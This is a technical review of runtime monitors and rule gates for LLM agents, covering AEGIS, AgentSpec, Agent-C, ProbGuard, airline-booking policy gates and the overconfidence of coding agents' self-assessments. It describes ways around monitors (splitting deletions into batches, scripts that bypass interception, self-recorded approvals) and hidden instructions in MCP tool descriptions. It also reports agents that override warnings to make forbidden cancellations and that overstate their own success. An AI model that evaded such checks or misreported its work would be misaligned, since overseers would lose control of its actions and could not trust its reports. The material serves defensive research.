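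AEGIS then allows the call, blocks it or marks it as pending. While a call is pending, the agent makes no further tool or model calls, and AEGIS checks for a reviewer's decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. The developer therefore doesn't have to build a separate pause, as they would with Cedar.

Yuan and colleagues tested AEGIS on 48 attacks that they selected, including 11 SQL injections (database commands hidden in ordinary input) and 11 prompt injections. AEGIS blocked all 48, but it wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls on a local installation, far less than the seconds a model often takes to respond.

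The perfect score is weak evidence that AEGIS would catch new attacks, because the researchers wrote the patterns and also chose the test cases from known techniques. They acknowledge that AEGIS may miss unfamiliar variants. The test contained only attacks, so it doesn't measure how well AEGIS catches honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong customer records.

The false alarm rate would depend on the agent's work. All six false alarms were legitimate SQL queries with an `OR` condition, which an agent handling insurance claims might write whenever someone asks for claims that are "open or disputed". Even at a rate of 1.2%, a run of 50 harmless calls would have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent.

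AEGIS also can't stop calls made outside the libraries it modifies. If an agent writes a script and runs it, AEGIS can inspect the command that starts the script, but requests sent from inside the script would bypass it. AgentCore's gateway covers only the calls developers route through it. Database permissions apply to every connection to the database, so they are worth keeping even with a monitor in place.

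### What the Model Context Protocol leaves unenforced

When an agent connects to a tool server through MCP, the server sends a list of tools with their descriptions and arguments. Microsoft points out that the protocol has no built-in step for checking whether this agent may call this tool with these arguments at this time. The tool descriptions also go directly to the model, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them.

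Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project in public preview as of April 2026, adds checks between the agent and the tool servers. It scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the model receives them. It also checks each call against rules written in Cedar or one of two other formats, and can allow the call, deny it or require approval.

To show why such checks are necessary, Microsoft tested an agent whose safety rules were only in its prompt, using 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones. Microsoft reports that the agent violated the rules in 26.67% of the adversarial scenarios, which corresponds to 12 of the 45. This was an internal test by a company with a product to promote, and it didn't measure how well the toolkit prevents violations. The toolkit also evaluates each call separately, so it can't yet detect a harmful sequence of calls that its rules allow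 individually.

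## AgentSpec and Agent-C: languages for writing agent rules

AgentSpec and Agent-C are research languages for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. An AgentSpec rule can directly require a pause, which a Cedar rule can't. Agent-C adds rules about order, such as requiring the agent to make one call before another.

### The parts of an AgentSpec rule

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines a rule as r = (η, P, E), where η is a triggering event, P is a set of predicates and E is a sequence of enforcement functions. The event can be a tool call the agent is about to make, a change in its surroundings, or its attempt to finish. A predicate is a Python function that returns true or false. If the event occurs and every predicate returns true, the agent has violated the rule, and AgentSpec runs the enforcement functions in order. The predicates therefore describe the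 forbidden situation, and because all of them must be true, a rule with an "or" has to be split into two.

AgentSpec has four kinds of enforcement. `stop` replaces the proposed action with the one that ends the run. `user_inspection` halts the agent until the user decides whether the action may proceed. `invoke_action` runs an action that the developer chose in advance, such as slowing a car down. `llm_self_examine`, the closest of the four to a gate's rejection, tells the model that it has violated a rule and has it plan a different action.

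### A rule that pauses a bulk deletion

In AgentSpec, the rule that a person must approve any deletion of more than 100 customers could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_bulk_delete
trigger
    delete_customers
check
    matches_over_100_customers
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The developer writes `matches_over_100_customers` as a function that applies the call's filter to the database and counts the results. Suppose the agent proposes to delete 403 inactive customers:

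1. The model writes a call to `delete_customers`. AgentSpec intercepts the call inside LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, before the tool runs.
2. The call matches the trigger. A call to a different tool would not, and the rule would have no effect on it.
3. The predicate counts 403 customers and returns true. For 80 customers it would return false, and the deletion would run.
4. No other predicates remain, so AgentSpec pauses the agent and prompts the user.
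5. If she approves, the tool deletes the customers. If she refuses, AgentSpec ends the run.

For the rule that protects customers with unpaid invoices, `llm_self_examine` would be a better choice than a refusal, because it would let the agent correct the filter in its call.

The agent could also get around the rule by accident. If it deleted the 403 customers in five batches of about 80, each call would pass.

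### Tests on code, household tasks and driving

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. Their results by category add up to 422 cases in which the agent tried to run a program, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper's headline figure of over 90% seems to leave out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs themselves and let 58 run because they were harmless, so about one pause in six was unnecessary, even though the test used only risky instructions.

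In a simulated household, the agent without rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, while its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented every violation. But the team had written the rules for code and household tasks from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so these results are weak evidence of how well the rules handle risks that nobody described. Rules that list what is allowed may handle those risks better. One such rule, which permitted pouring only onto listed objects such as houseplants, covered 96 of the 250 household hazards.

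The checks add almost no time, though a pause for user input lasts until the user answers. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for code and 1.11 milliseconds for household tasks, in runs that averaged 25.4 and 9.82 seconds.

### Rules about order

The rule "Verify the customer's identity before reading her order" involves two calls. The call that reads the order is identical whether or not the agent has verified her identity, so a gate that checks only that call can't enforce the rule. AgentSpec can pass the run so far to a predicate, and a developer could write Python code to search it, but the language itself can't express that one call must come before another.

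Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, designed Agent-C for such rules. In one of their tests, a customer asks to return a digital camera and gives an order number. They first protected the agent with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether another model follows a written policy. The agent read the order and disclosed its details without checking who was asking. In shortened form, the Agent-C rule against this is:

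```
before(
  get_order_details(order_id=id), True,
  f: find_user_id_by_email(email=.*),
  state(order_belongs_to(id)) == output(f)
    && output(f) != "Error: user not found"
)
```

The first line inside the brackets names the restricted call and the condition under which the rule applies, here always. The rest names the call that must come earlier and the conditions it must meet. The lookup has to have found a user, and that user has to own the order. Without the second condition, a customer who had verified her own identity could read anybody's order. With P as the restricted call, P′ as the earlier one, and φ₁ and φ₂ as the two conditions, the rule means:

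∀t: (the call at t is P and φ₁ holds) ⇒ ∃t′ < t: (the call at t′ is P′ and φ₂ holds)

Agent-C also has `After`, which requires a later call, and `Seq`, which requires two calls in a given order. `Before` has no effect if the agent never makes the restricted call, whereas `Seq` fails unless both calls happen. `Forall` requires a condition to hold for every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires it to hold for at least one.

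### Checking a call during generation

Agent-C keeps a list of the agent's calls, their outputs and the relevant database values. It translates this list, the proposed call and the rules into logical formulas. A program called an SMT solver then checks whether the run could still satisfy every rule. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call before the tool runs.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls generation directly. It checks the type of each argument as the model writes it, and can discard one bad argument while keeping the rest. The solver then checks the completed call. If the call fails this check, Agent-C returns to the point where the model chose the tool and samples again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation. Closed models such as GPT-5 don't give access to the necessary token probabilities, so Agent-C must request a whole new call. If the attempts run out, the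 model receives an error message.

With Qwen3-8B on retail tasks, asking again used about 31% more input tokens than going back and lowered the share of completed tasks from 42.1% to 36.5%.

Agent-C doesn't pause the run for a reviewer. For actions that need the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records the customer's approval in the list of calls. A `before` rule can then require that record before the action runs. But the agent apparently calls this tool itself, so the record is no more trustworthy than an `approved: true` that the model writes into a call.

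### Agent-C against other guardrails

The main test used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It had 115 ordinary retail tasks, and the researchers added 17 in which the customer asks for something forbidden. They ran each test three times.

| Agent | Followed the rules | Completed the task within the rules | Carried out a forbidden request |
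|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 19.6% |
| with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 91.9% | 71.0% | 3.9% |
| with Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 0% |

The first two percentage columns cover the ordinary tasks, and the last covers the forbidden requests. Agent-C's 100% is expected by design, since no call runs unless the solver accepts it. The result shows that the enforcement works, but the written rules can still differ from the company's policy. For example, the retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The Agent-C rule, as printed, checks only that the payment method's name contains "gift_card", so something else would have to check that the card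 belongs to the customer.

Part of the gain in completed tasks comes from counting a task as completed only if the agent also followed the rules, so Qwen3-32B alone could not have scored above 37.7%. The comparison with AgentSpec also depends on how well Kamath's team wrote the AgentSpec rules. On airline tasks, AgentSpec completed slightly more than Agent-C with the same model (38.7% against 35.8%). Agent-C was also slower, averaging 480 seconds per ordinary task with Qwen3-32B, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 with no guardrail.

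### Rules written by language models

Writing rules takes skill, so both teams had a language model write them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 a description of each agent and a few sample rules. Its rules caught 87.3% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios, compared with all eight for the handwritten rules.

For household tasks, the paper reports a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. Precision normally means the share of stopped actions that were dangerous, and recall the share of dangerous actions that the rules stopped. But the paper also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases the rules caught, which would make it the recall. It is therefore unclear whether the rules missed about 4% of the dangerous cases or about 29%.

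Some of o1's rules were too narrow, protecting the configuration files named in its examples but not similar ones. Others were too broad. When told to prevent unsafe pouring, o1 banned all pouring, including watering a plant. A person reading the rules would notice the pouring ban at once but would have much more trouble spotting a missing file.

Kamath and colleagues had more success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C rules, with which Qwen3-8B scored 100% for following the rules and 42.1% for completing tasks, the same as with the handwritten rules. The generated rules contained some unnecessary checks. The retail policy was probably easier to translate because it already named specific conditions, whereas "prevent unsafe pouring" leaves the model to work out what is unsafe.

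### What a monitor cannot enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that observe only the run so far and can only stop it. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen. Any violation of such a rule happens at a definite step and can't be undone later, so the monitor can stop the run just before that step.

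Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. For an agent, the rule might be "never email anyone outside the company after opening a medical record". The identity check is also a safety property, and Basin (2012) includes access rules that depend on earlier actions among those a monitor can enforce. Schneider warns that the developer must identify every way to send a message, which is difficult when the agent has a shell.

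Such a monitor can't enforce a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "every customer whose return the agent accepts eventually gets a refund". The agent never definitely breaks this rule while it is running, because it could still pay the refund in the next step. Stopping the run would prevent the agent from paying it.

A limit of 20 tool calls would turn this rule into a safety property. The monitor could then enforce it by halting the run before the limit, although the customer still wouldn't get her money. The monitor couldn't enforce a limit of ten minutes, because it can't stop time from passing. Pausing the agent for a review could even make it miss the deadline.

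This limit affects `After` in Agent-C. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets the run continue as long as the agent could still close any open files. If the model tries to finish before closing them, Agent-C ends the run with an error, and its guarantee doesn't cover runs that end this way.

A monitor that can add its own actions can enforce some of these rules. In AgentSpec, a developer could write a rule that runs when the agent tries to finish, checks for an unpaid refund and pays it through `invoke_action`. This works only if the run reaches that point and the software can calculate the correct amount.

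### ProbGuard: estimating risk from past runs

AgentSpec and Agent-C usually act when the agent is about to break a rule. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a monitor that acts earlier, when past runs suggest that the agent is likely to break one. In its example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard reduces each moment to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one combination follows another. The stove came on next in 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began with the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, so ProbGuard gives that change a probability of 16.85%.

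The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state. ProbGuard uses it to calculate the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold θ.

Suppose an agent that deletes inactive customers has either checked a sample of the matching customers or not. In past runs, 98% of agents that had checked went on to delete the right customers. Of those that hadn't, 50% went on to check, 30% deleted the right customers without checking and 20% deleted the wrong ones. The probability of staying safe is 0.98 after the check and 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.79 before it. With θ = 0.9, ProbGuard would intervene only before the check. ProbGuard doesn't use the model's stated confidence, so an agent that reported 99% before checking would still get 0.79. A good filter and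 a bad one would also get the same score, because the chain records only whether the agent has checked.

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the model's prompt.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
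| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping prevented nearly all the unsafe runs but also most of the useful ones. A warning kept far more of the useful runs, but it relied on the model to respond well, and 14.1% of runs were still unsafe.

ProbGuard showed a similar trade-off in the driving tests, which were run on software that doesn't use a language model. At θ = 0.7, it warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead but raised a false alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 15.84 and 0.01 seconds ahead, and the shortest were too late to be useful.

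ProbGuard's chain ignores how the agent reached its current state, so it misses any risk that depends on earlier steps unless the developer includes those steps among the true-or-false facts. Wang and Wei used only 30 runs for each task, though their own analysis called for at least 530 to guarantee the accuracy of the household estimates. Even if all 30 runs were safe, a true failure rate of nearly 10% would be plausible, so 30 runs can't show whether an agent meets a threshold of 0.98.

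## Rule checks on an airline-booking agent

Enforcing rules usually reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, as AgentSpec did in the simulated household. But it can increase that number if the blocked actions would have ruined the task. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that four short checks raised an airline-booking agent's share of completed tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

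The tasks come from τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to the τ-bench tests used for Agent-C. Its airline database contains 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six tools for reading it and six for changing it. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer. The agent has the airline's policy in its prompt, and it completes a task if the database ends in the right state and it has given any information the customer needed.

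### Silent policy violations

The original airline tools in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) enforce only part of the policy. A booking fails if the payment method isn't in the customer's profile. But the agent enters how many bags to charge for, and the tools don't check that number against the customer's baggage allowance.

Reddy and colleagues call a tool "policy-permissive" if it accepts any well-formed call, even when the policy forbids the change. A self-enforcing tool checks the policy itself and, if the change is forbidden, returns an error without changing anything.

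The airline allows customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking. After that, they can cancel only if the airline cancelled a flight, the ticket is business class or they have insurance. Suppose a customer has an uninsured economy ticket that she bought 13 days ago, and the airline hasn't cancelled any of her flights. If the agent calls `cancel_reservation`, the tool still finds the reservation, sets its status to "cancelled" and returns the updated record. The agent then tells her that it has cancelled the booking. No error appears in the run, and the agent's closing message is not a reliable warning either, because agents often misjudge their own success.

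In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed with gpt-4o-mini, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. Some of these failures may not have broken the policy, because booking a permitted flight on the wrong date also leaves a wrong database and no error.

### What the gates check

Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

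The gate reads data but never changes it, and it uses neither a language model nor the benchmark's answers. The main experiment used four gates:

| Gate | Calls it checks | When it rejects a call |
|---|---|---|
| `cancellation_eligibility` | Cancelling a reservation | The fare, timing, insurance or flights already flown rule it out |
| `baggage_allowance` | Changing the bags | The call misprices free bags or removes bags against the policy |
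| `passenger_count` | Changing the passengers | The number of passengers would change |
| `must_read_before_write` | Any change to a record | The agent hasn't read that record in this session |

The last gate also needs a log of what the agent has read, so its inputs go slightly beyond the definition.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes one refusal by a similar gate, with 16 rules that a language model wrote from the same policy. In task 38, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that meets none of the airline's four conditions for cancelling. The agent asks her to confirm, she does, and it calls `cancel_reservation`. The gate checks the reservation and returns a refusal that lists the conditions. The agent then explains to her why none of them applies. The reservation stays in place, and the agent completes the task without a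 pause or a human reviewer.

The gate uses the stored record, so a customer's false claim doesn't affect it. In task 48, the customer says she booked that morning, but the record shows a booking from 13 days ago, according to SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a test by a vendor of rule-enforcement software. Reddy and colleagues' agents refused the cancellation in 16 of 16 trials with gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. A stronger model may not need the gate, since Claude Opus 4.5 got this task right in all five of SASY's trials with only the policy in its prompt.

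### Results with and without gates

Reddy and colleagues used a corrected version of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original tasks, including wrong answer keys.

| Agent | Trials per task | Completed without gates | Completed with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
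| gpt-4o-mini, new seeds | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The replication used new random seeds, so the first result probably wasn't luck. Tripling the trials didn't narrow the interval, though, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks. Both runs also tested the gates on those same tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how the gates would handle new ones. The gpt-5.2 result has no replication, and its interval almost reaches zero.

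The gates also made gpt-4o-mini more consistent. It completed 8.0% of tasks in all five trials without them and 26.0% with them.

If the gates caused the gain, it should appear on the tasks where they rejected something. With gpt-4o-mini, they did so on 26 tasks, and success on those rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, which accounts for 25 of the 31 extra successes. On the other 24 tasks, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could easily be chance. With gpt-5.2, success rose from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where the gates rejected something and fell slightly on the rest.

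Even with the gates, gpt-4o-mini failed two thirds of its trials on the tasks where the gates were triggered. On task 39, it kept getting the same refusal and failed all five trials. A monitor could pause a run like that after a few refusals and hand it to a person.

The gain could come from blocking the call or from telling the agent why. Reddy and colleagues didn't separate the two, but Zhang and colleagues tested something close to it with Qwen3-235B, in 100 runs for each version:

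| What the agent received | Completed tasks | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| The policy in its prompt | 39% | 26 |
| The policy, plus the relevant facts and rules with each record | 52% | 4 |
| The policy, plus a warning it could override | 49% | 8 |
| The policy, plus a gate | 54% | 0 |

The last three completion rates are too close to rank, so information may explain much of the gain in completed tasks. Only the gate stopped every change its rules forbade. The agent overrode eight of the 30 warnings and broke the rule, usually under pressure from the customer. In task 1, the customer claims the airline has already approved a forbidden cancellation, according to the task descriptions on Hugging Face. The agent got the warning, then cancelled the booking as a "goodwill gesture".

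### Gate precision and the cost of a false block

To measure each gate's precision, Reddy and colleagues counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the call. They audited the four gates and a fifth candidate, `basic_economy`, and removed each in turn from the set of five:

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Precision | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
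| `cancellation_eligibility` | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| `must_read_before_write` | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| `baggage_allowance` | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| `basic_economy` | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| `passenger_count` | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

They conclude that the cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the gain. It made half of the rejections, all of them correct, and was the only gate whose removal lowered success. But that removal lowered success by only 2, presumably percentage points, compared with a gain of 12. Removing the passenger gate, which never made a mistake, apparently raised success by 4. These changes may be mostly noise, and running the agent with only the cancellation gate would be a better test.

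A false block denies the customer something the policy allows. The agent may tell her that the airline forbids it, try a worse alternative or keep repeating the call. The baggage gate wrongly blocked 40 calls and stopped two violations, so it is worth having only if a violation does more than 20 times as much harm as a false block. A mispriced bag is unlikely to do that much harm. The developer should fix the gate, or at least have it pause the run so that a person can approve the change.

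Precision also doesn't measure how many violations a gate misses. Zhang and colleagues replayed their rules over 200 recorded runs by gpt-4.1-mini. Of the runs the rules flagged, 92% contained a wrong change, but the rules caught only 71% of the runs in which the agent made a change it should not have made at all.

Some false blocks are hard to find even with an audit. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn the airline's policy into rules for a gate. One rule blocked all changes to basic economy flights, as the policy seems to require, but the policy lets these customers upgrade their cabin. The agent uses the same tool for both kinds of change, so the rule blocked upgrades too. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets did not reveal it. They found it by having another model review the refusals against the full policy.

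### Tools that enforce their own rules

Reddy and colleagues also tested gates where they expected little benefit. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already check many conditions, such as whether an order is still pending. On eight of these tasks, gates lowered successes from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. On 200 entries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of how accurately models call functions, a gate never fired.

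But the retail tools don't enforce the whole policy. Yu and colleagues found that 188 of 611 retail changes by an agent without gates broke a rule, most often because the agent hadn't asked the customer to confirm. Their gate reduced this to 40 of 582, while the share of completed tasks changed little (52.4% to 50.2%). The benchmark mostly doesn't detect missing confirmations because the final database is the same whether or not the agent asked first. Gates may therefore prevent violations that matter to the company without raising a retail agent's score.

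### Which rules stored data can decide

A gate like Reddy and colleagues' can enforce a rule only if the stored data and the call's arguments show whether the call complies. The database records fare class, booking time and membership level, but not whether the customer has a good reason to cancel, so the gate can't enforce a rule that depends on that reason.

A gate can't fully check even the cancellation rule against the database. The airline's insurance covers only some reasons for cancelling, and a friend's birthday isn't one of them. The database records whether the customer bought insurance, but her reason for cancelling appears only in the conversation. A gate that accepts any insured reservation will therefore allow some forbidden cancellations. The alternative is to send insured cancellations to a person.

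Software can only partly determine whether a customer has confirmed a change. Yu and colleagues' gate records the customer's own messages, ignores the agent's claims about them and accepts each "yes" for only one change. Whether one "yes" should cover several changes that the agent announced together is a matter of interpretation. Counting it for all of them lowers the share of retail changes that broke a rule without the gate from 30.8% to 13.6%.

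The rule must also check the right record. In SASY's task 43, a customer wants to cancel a basic economy booking but also has a business-class one. Nine of the ten rule sets that SASY's software generated allowed the cancellation because of the business-class booking.

Stored data also can't show which permitted change the customer wanted. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B made a wrong change in 57 of 200 runs, but their rules would have fired in only seven. In most of the others, the agent made a tool call that the policy allowed but entered the wrong flight, payment or passenger details. A monitor would need another signal to catch these mistakes, such as low confidence.

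Using a language model's judgement inside the gate can lower an agent's performance. PM-Bench tests whether an agent can recognise from free text when a planned action is due. On this test, such a gate blocked about 22 of Qwen3.6-35B's choices per run, 17 of which were correct, and the agent's score fell from 0.63 to 0.55.

### When a gate crashes or lacks data

Reddy and colleagues' gates fail open. If a gate's code crashes, the system logs the error and lets the call run, so the crash doesn't block legitimate work. But a permissive tool will then carry out a forbidden call without an error, which the gate was meant to prevent. For example, if a missing booking date crashes the cancellation gate, the gate won't enforce its rule on any reservation without a date.

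A gate that fails closed blocks the call when its check crashes. This is safer for changes that are hard to undo, but one bug could stop every cancellation. Pausing the run is often better than blocking the call or letting it through, because a crash is no evidence of whether the rules allow the call, and a person can check the booking. For an action that is easy to reverse, it is reasonable to fail open, which lets the call through.

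A gate can also wrongly let a call through without crashing. Yu and colleagues note that if the relevant fact is missing, a rule that forbids a call under some condition lets it through, whereas a rule that requires a condition blocks it. They prefer the second form for confirmation and authorization, but it can block too much. One rule their language model wrote required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools that authenticate her. This would have stopped every conversation at the first step, but their software caught the problem before the rule took effect.

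In their tests on a simulated Slack workspace, one rule never fired because it checked an argument that the tool didn't have. Replacing it with a broader rule reduced successful prompt-injection attacks from 15 of 105 to none, but it also reduced the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

### What the older model limits

gpt-4o-mini is a small, old model that failed most of the tasks, so the gates had many violations to catch. They fired in 83 of its 250 trials and in 43 of 250 for gpt-5.2, which itself predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models. The gpt-5.2 result suggests that more capable models still attempt forbidden changes, but it gives only a rough idea of how much gates would help them. Reddy and colleagues also didn't test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have produced some of the same gain.

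A model's size is a poor guide to how much rule checks would help it. Zhang and colleagues' rules would have fired in 24% of runs by Qwen3-235B, but in only 3.5% by Qwen3.6-35B and 3% by the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The gate raised the largest model's success by 15 points and made no clear difference to Qwen3.6-35B. The benefit also depends on the mix of requests. On eight tasks that Reddy and colleagues chose for provoking violations, gpt-4o-mini gained 30 points. A developer can estimate the benefit for a particular agent by applying the rules to its past runs and counting how often they would have fired.

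## Coding agents that estimate their own success

No access rule can show whether a coding agent's patch (its change to a program's files) fixes the bug. Tests catch some bad patches, but a newly reported bug often has no test yet. A monitor that pauses doubtful patches therefore needs an estimate of success, and the model is the easiest source. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that models' estimates of their own success were far too high and barely separated working patches from broken ones.

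### Estimates before and after the work

The researchers drew 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require changes to an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and tests showed which patches worked. A second agent, running on the same model as the first, estimated the probability of success. It could read files and search the project's history, but it couldn't run code, so it couldn't test the patch.

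The second agent made its estimates at points where a monitor might pause the run. Before the work began, it based its estimate on only the task description and the project's files. It then reviewed the first agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards it reviewed the finished patch twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with instructions to look for bugs first.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
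|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
| AUROC with the bug-finding prompt | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

The brackets give 95% intervals where the paper states them. Only one interval lies entirely above 0.5, and it starts at 0.51. With as few as 22 successes per model, the study is too small to distinguish a weak signal from none. The overconfidence is much clearer, since every model's mean estimate was at least 34 points too high. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so a threshold could separate almost none of them.

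All three models ranked tasks slightly better before the work than after it, even though they had less information then. The differences are too small to be conclusive, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not find the exact name of the setting without outside documentation. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after reading the finished patch, but the patch failed.

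In a smaller test on 25 tasks, both models were overconfident whether they reviewed their own patches or each other's. On average, GPT estimated a 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's, so the models didn't consistently rate their own patches higher.

### Falling confidence during the run

A monitor could also pause the run when the agent's confidence falls, before the agent wastes more time. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, the mean estimated chance of success fell from 58% to 17% for Claude, from 67% to 47% for GPT and from 87% to 67% for Gemini.

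The agents' confidence fell in both successful and failed runs, and the mean estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points against 38), so a monitor that paused on a large drop would have stopped those runs a little more often. Gemini was a partial exception, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point. Confidence may have fallen in general because half-finished code looks wrong even when the agent is on track.

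### A threshold of 70%

A monitor could accept any patch with an estimated chance of success of at least 70% and pause the rest for a person to review. By Chow's rule, that threshold is right when accepting a bad patch is a little over three times as bad as having a person review a patch. In the study, 72% of the failing patches would have met this threshold under the ordinary review.

The three models together produced about 84 working patches and 216 failing ones. A monitor that accepted 72% of the failing patches would have let through about 156. Even if it had also accepted every working patch, only 84 of the 240 accepted patches, or 35%, would have worked. With no monitor and every patch accepted, 28% would have worked.

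The bug-finding prompt lowered the share of failing patches that were accepted to 45%. By the same calculation, at most 46% of the accepted patches would have worked. In one task, an agent had to add a new identifier to a book catalogue's search results, and its patch failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer read further, noticed that a later function would drop the new field from the output, and gave it a 25% chance.

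Lower estimates are only useful if they fall more for bad patches than for good ones. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failing patches and 11 on working ones, so the new prompt made it more pessimistic but no better at telling the two apart. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8. This suggests that the prompt helped both models find real faults, though either difference could be due to chance. The bug-finding review also raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

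### Why recalibration doesn't rescue the threshold

Software can correct overconfident estimates. If patches rated 90% likely to work succeed only 40% of the time, it can replace 90% with 40%. Platt scaling does this by fitting an S-shaped curve to past estimates and outcomes. It reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

But Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. A simplified example with GPT's averages shows what this does to the threshold. Suppose the reviewer gives 100 patches one of two scores, and 35 of the patches work:

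| Estimate | Patches | Working patches | Estimate after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58 | 24 | 41% |
| 50% | 42 | 11 | 26% |

The mean estimate is 73% and the AUROC is 0.58, as in the study. Before rescaling, a threshold of 70% accepts 58 patches, 34 of them broken. After rescaling, the estimates are perfectly calibrated but none is above 41%, so the same threshold pauses all 100 patches. Lowering the threshold to 30% accepts the same 58 patches, including the 34 broken ones. Real scores take more than two values, so a few patches could end up well above 41%, but with such weak discrimination most would stay fairly close to the 35% base rate.

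Pausing everything may well be the right decision, but a rule could do that without a confidence score.

*How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) gives a real example of a useless score with a low expected calibration error (ECE). Grotov and Malykh predicted whether the code in a coding agent's next step would run without an error. Always predicting the average success rate gave an ECE of 0.008, compared with 0.024 for their trained score.

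*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for models that write single programs. On two sets of programming problems, recalibration brought the estimates much closer to the outcomes, but the recalibrated estimates were hardly better than predicting the average pass rate for every program.

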